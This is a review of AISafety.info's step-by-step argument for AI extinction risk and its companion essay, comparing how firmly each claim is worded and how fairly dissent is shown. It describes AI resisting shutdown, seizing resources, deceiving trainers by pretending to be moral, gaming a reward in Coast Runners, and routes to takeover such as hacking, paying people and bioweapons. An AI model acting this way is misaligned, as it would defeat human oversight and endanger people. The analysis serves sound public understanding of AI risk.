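The series has twelve numbered articles, and the writers end the twelfth by promising another on why experts' concern has not led to a coherent response. The titles show which claims the writers hedge. In the table, a step is "needed" if this argument for extinction risk would fail without it.

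| Step | Claim | Wording | Role in the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI is advancing fast | firm | supports step 2 |
| 2 | AI may attain human level soon | "may" | needed, though "soon" affects only the timing |
| 3 | Human level is not the limit | firm | needed |
| 4 | The road to superintelligence may be short | "may" | affects the timing |
| 5 | AI may pursue goals | "may" | needed |
| 6 | AI's goals may not match ours | "may" | needed |
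| 7 | Different goals may bring AI into conflict with us | "may" | needed |
| 8 | AI can win a conflict against us | firm | needed |
| 9 | Defeat may be irreversibly catastrophic | "may" | needed |
| 10 | Advanced AI is a big deal even if we keep control | firm | separate |
| 11 | AI could have huge benefits if we get things right | "could" | separate |
| 12 | Experts are highly concerned | firm | outside support for the whole case |
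| 13 | Humanity has no real plan | firm | makes the danger harder to avoid |

AISafety.info's *AI is advancing fast* starts with the inputs to AI, using estimates from the research group Epoch AI. Each year, spending grows 2.6-fold, the computation a dollar buys grows 1.35-fold, and software becomes three times as efficient. Spending and hardware together therefore multiply computing power by about 3.5 a year, and better software raises the effective growth to about 10.5-fold. These rates can't account for all of the past growth. At 3.5-fold a year, computing power would have grown about forty million times from 2010 to 2024, but the article puts the increase for the largest models in the billions.

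They then describe what AI could do in April 2025. It had made only modest progress on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of problems that are hard even for experts, "although we haven't checked in the past hour". That assessment is now out of date. The best model scored 8% in the benchmark's paper, Phan and colleagues' *Humanity's Last Exam* (January 2025). In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported a score of 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools.

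For step 2, AISafety.info argues that AI took only a few years to go from high-school to PhD-level answers in science, mathematics and programming, and that there is no wide agreement on what it still lacks. It adds that forecasts based on computing power tend to predict AGI in the coming decades. Because company founders might exaggerate for financial gain, the site also cites two leading academic researchers, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who expect AGI in 5 to 20 years. It also quotes Yann LeCun, a well-known sceptic, who now uses "very far" to mean "several years".

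The writers word this step more strongly on LessWrong, where they give reasons to think "we'll see" human-level AI soon, than on the Effective Altruism Forum, where they wrote "we may see" it. They are more careful in a separate article, *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?* In an older copy of that article, they call the forecasts speculative and subject to selection bias. In a footnote to the other copy, they explain that people who expect AGI soon are more likely to study AI safety.

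The firm title of AISafety.info's step 3, *Human-level is not the limit*, is reasonable because the page only has to show that much more capable minds are possible. Evolution could not plan ahead when it shaped the human brain, and human heads had to fit through the birth canal. A computer can fill a warehouse, send signals millions of times faster than a brain, and copy a trained system like any other file. AISafety.info's version on the Effective Altruism Forum also suggested that AI could search a larger space of algorithms and become "qualitatively smarter". The website's version omits this point, which was the hardest for a newcomer to picture.

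How quickly AI would pass the human level is less certain. AISafety.info's *The road from human-level to superintelligent AI may be short* points to chess and Go, where programs took only years to go from matching the best players to far surpassing them. Its main argument is that AI will increasingly help to develop AI. It acknowledges a debate about speed but says that even the gradual scenarios take "years, not centuries", a contrast that leaves out the possibility of decades.

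By late 2026 this was no longer only a prediction, although the evidence was mixed. METR, an independent evaluator, estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. But Google DeepMind had reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026).

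None of this makes AI dangerous in the site's sense unless it has goals. AISafety.info's *AI may pursue goals* argues that anyone can turn a good planning tool into an agent by telling it to keep thinking of actions that serve a goal and carrying them out. It argues that companies will want to do this because a human supervisor slows down a more competent machine, and that even if most companies refrain, someone else will build an agent for their own reasons.

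Step 6, AISafety.info's *AI’s goals may not match ours*, explains why the goals could be wrong:

- Developers can't see what an AI values, because training produces vast tables of numbers that they barely understand.
- They don't know what to tell it to value. Someone could write a page about what makes a good car, forget to mention noise, and end up with a car that deafens its driver.
- They don't know how to make an AI adopt the values they choose. Training it to act morally might only teach it to pretend.

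The writers add that there may be only one chance to get a superintelligence's goals right, since one with the wrong goals might resist correction. A reader on LessWrong objected that human goals are often selfish and short-sighted, so perhaps nobody should want an AI to share them. The writers partly address this in step 9, where they say that today's values may turn out to be bad on reflection, but that an AI would not reflect in the right way unless people had aligned it or used it to do so.

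Given such a mismatch, step 7 is that the AI would have reason to work against people who might interfere, and step 8 is that it could win. *AI can win a conflict against us*, the AISafety.info article for step 8, compares people with chimpanzees, which are stronger but less intelligent, and with someone playing chess against Magnus Carlsen. A weak player can't predict Carlsen's moves but can predict the result. The LessWrong version asked whether an AI could seize control and went straight to the chimpanzee comparison. The website's copy makes the claim firmer by first answering that "it seems pretty clear" that a strongly superhuman AI could. It also gives readers more reason to question the claim, with a new footnote on a debate about whether several misaligned AIs would restrain one another or join forces.

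Chess players start with the same pieces, but people would enter this conflict in control of nearly all the world's factories, weapons and power stations. The writers' argument therefore also depends on their list of ways an AI could overcome that disadvantage, which includes paying people, hacking devices and developing biological weapons. They note that the chess comparison works only if the real world has enough strategies to choose from, and think it plainly does.

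Step 9, AISafety.info's *Defeat may be irreversibly catastrophic*, argues that survivors of a pandemic or a nuclear war could rebuild, while an AI that took control for long-term purposes would keep it. The AI might kill people because they could build a rival, or use the planet in ways that made it uninhabitable. The writers say people might survive, but think a much worse future is likely even then.

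The series then widens with *Advanced AI is a big deal even if we don't lose control*, which covers misuse, unemployment, concentrated power and the possible welfare of AI systems, all outside the site's main subject. *If we get things right, AI could have huge benefits* separates gains its writers confidently expect, such as better medicine, from speculative ones, such as a cure for ageing. These articles make the series more balanced, but someone could accept both and still reject the argument for extinction risk.

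That argument depends on seven steps (2, 3 and 5 to 9). Most are easy to accept individually because they are worded with "may", but the doubts compound. A reader who gives each step a 90% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, arrives at about a 48% chance of catastrophe. At 70% each, it is about 8%. The writers give no such numbers, so two readers could agree with every title and still disagree greatly about the danger. But people will probably build many powerful systems, and the steps have to hold for only one of them.

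### The narrative introduction

A 2025 copy of AISafety.info's *A case for AI safety* covers much of the same material in one essay. The writers argue that human-level AI is approaching, that nobody understands how modern AI works, and that the stakes rise as AI becomes more capable. They explain why misaligned systems might take over and how that would lead to extinction, and finish by discussing the experts who are worried and the race between companies and countries.

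The site uses a boat in the video game Coast Runners to show that AI can learn the wrong goal. Researchers trained an AI to get a high score and expected it to win races. Instead, it circled to collect power-ups and never finished the course. Newcomers can understand this real example without technical knowledge.

However, the writers present the boat as an example of a gap between the goal people intend and the goal an AI learns. The AI pursued exactly what the researchers had rewarded. In terms of step 6, the researchers had given it the wrong thing to value, so the case is not evidence that an AI might fail to adopt a well-chosen goal.

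Their next example is ChatGPT, whose users got around its safeguards within days of its release. In the essay, they present this as a small instance of the alignment problem. In step 6 of the step-by-step version, they call the alignment of smarter-than-human systems "a different question" from preventing offensive or harmful outputs, which they think companies mostly manage to do. That version is more careful, because a clever prompt can get around a chatbot's safeguards even if the chatbot has no goals of its own.

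### The orange peeler and the coffee supplier

Both introductions use an imaginary machine to explain why different goals could lead to conflict. The machine in AISafety.info's *Different goals may bring AI into conflict with us* is Peelie, a robot that cares only about peeling oranges. Peelie has reasons to acquire money for oranges and knives, to stop people from turning it off, and to seize its building. It also has a reason to seize the country, in case people there try to stop it from seizing the building. The article says this scenario is unrealistic, since nobody is likely to give such a powerful machine a single goal, but that the same reasoning applies to more complicated goals.

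In the essay, a superintelligent AI must make sure its owner never runs out of coffee. It first orders supplies. When deliveries become unreliable, it arranges its own transport, and when the climate threatens the crop, it acquires land and controls the weather. Finally, it prevents people from shutting it down. The writers call the example contrived and move on to an AI meant to reduce global conflict. This AI gradually takes control of armies, banks and communications, and might then decide to "pump us full of heroin", by which point there would be "nothing we could do to stop it".

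The coffee story is easier to follow because each action responds to a new problem, while Peelie's reasons are given as a list. It also answers the objection that nobody would build a barista with unlimited power. But a story needs specific events, and readers may remember the heroin better than the condition that the AI must already be both superintelligent and misaligned. The Peelie example has clearer limits. The writers add that an AI would not need to become conscious or hate anyone, and that it gains from challenging human control only if it succeeds.

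A forum reader asked why Peelie couldn't have a second goal of not harming people. The same objection applies to the coffee supplier. The team replied that whether a typical superintelligence would place significant value on humans was "a key question", and that the threat would be much smaller if it did, and referred the reader to step 6. The imaginary machines therefore illustrate what a system might do if it placed no value on people. The argument that a real system would be like that depends almost entirely on the difficulties in step 6.

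The team then asked the reader whether the article was "epistemically co-operative", meaning that it made its assumptions clear and was written to explain rather than persuade. This is a stricter standard than the promise not to advocate a policy.

### Experts and dissenters

AISafety.info's *Experts are highly concerned* (step 12) reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25%, and that Bengio gave 20%. Hinton's own estimate is over 50%, but he lowers it to 10 to 20% because others disagree. The page also notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said less about the dangers recently.

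The site's writers call it "an extraordinary claim" that companies talk about extinction to promote their products, because firms rarely gain by saying that their products could cause huge harm. This dismisses the claim too quickly, since a company might want to appear uniquely powerful or uniquely responsible. The writers do then turn to academics with less commercial interest, and they cite a survey in which specialists in alignment and existential risk gave a median estimate of 30% for the chance of an existential disaster from misaligned AI. People who consider the risk large have more reason to specialise in it, but the writers don't repeat the warning about selection bias from their article on forecasts.

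One AISafety.info article names LeCun and Andrew Ng, another leading AI scientist, as people who dismiss the risk. Another, *Do people seriously worry about existential risk from AI?*, also calls LeCun a vocal sceptic. Neither article gives the sceptics' reasons, though step 12 links to news reports about them.

The essay is weaker on this point. It names Hinton, Bengio, Altman and others on the worried side but no dissenters. The writers say that some people believe AGI is decades away and others believe it can be controlled like any other technology. They then conclude that it is "no longer reasonable" to dismiss the risk as a fringe concern. The evidence supports that conclusion, but a view can be common among experts and still be wrong. They also refer to a "growing consensus among experts", even though they write in their opening summary that experts argue over whether people will lose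 control of AI.

Even the people whose views the site promises to represent disagree with one another. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports on interviews with 17 AI safety experts. Many thought that the main threat was a takeover by misaligned AI, but the interviewer found more opposition to the standard views than expected, and a field more divided than outsiders might think. The sample is too small to show how common each position is, but the interviews do show that the essay, which has two sentences on dissent, would give readers a misleading picture of the field.

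### Informing and persuading

The essay is also more certain of the outcome than the series. One of its headings is "AI Takeover Leads to Human Extinction", while step 9 of the series uses "may" and considers that people might survive. In step 8, a misaligned superintelligence "may well" find a winning plan, but the essay refers to the "inevitability" of defeat. The team wrote both, so the difference is one of style, and the essay gives no additional evidence for its greater confidence. Phrases such as "Read that again" and "Time to pay attention" are also meant to persuade.

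On policy, the writers come close to breaking their promise. They report that a growing group of people see slowing or stopping AI development as "a necessary first step", and add that nobody can currently enforce a pause across companies and countries. This is still information, because they attribute the proposal to others and don't endorse it, but they don't explain why anyone opposes a pause. Near the end, they advocate a general direction, though not a particular policy, when they hope that better understanding will create the will to "demand better safeguards" and move resources into safety research.

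The rest of the site is fairer than the essay. It answers many objections, such as the idea that we could simply turn the AI off, and AISafety.info's *What are some other introductions to AI safety?* directs readers to a separate article of counterarguments. The same page lists alignment researcher Paul Christiano's critique of Yudkowsky's case for expecting catastrophe. However, newcomers have to go looking for these. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* puts selected counterarguments directly below the argument they dispute, so readers see them before moving on. The AISafety.info team could do the same, though this would make its articles longer.

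People who read only part of the sequence could also come away convinced only that AI is powerful, a harm that aisafety.info had warned funders about in 2023. The first four steps cover how capable AI is and could become, and the difficulty of alignment doesn't get its own article until step 6. The 2024 recordings of chatbot visitors suggest that many people would not get that far. The essay handles this better because its summary, which comes before the first section, mentions that nobody knows how these systems work.
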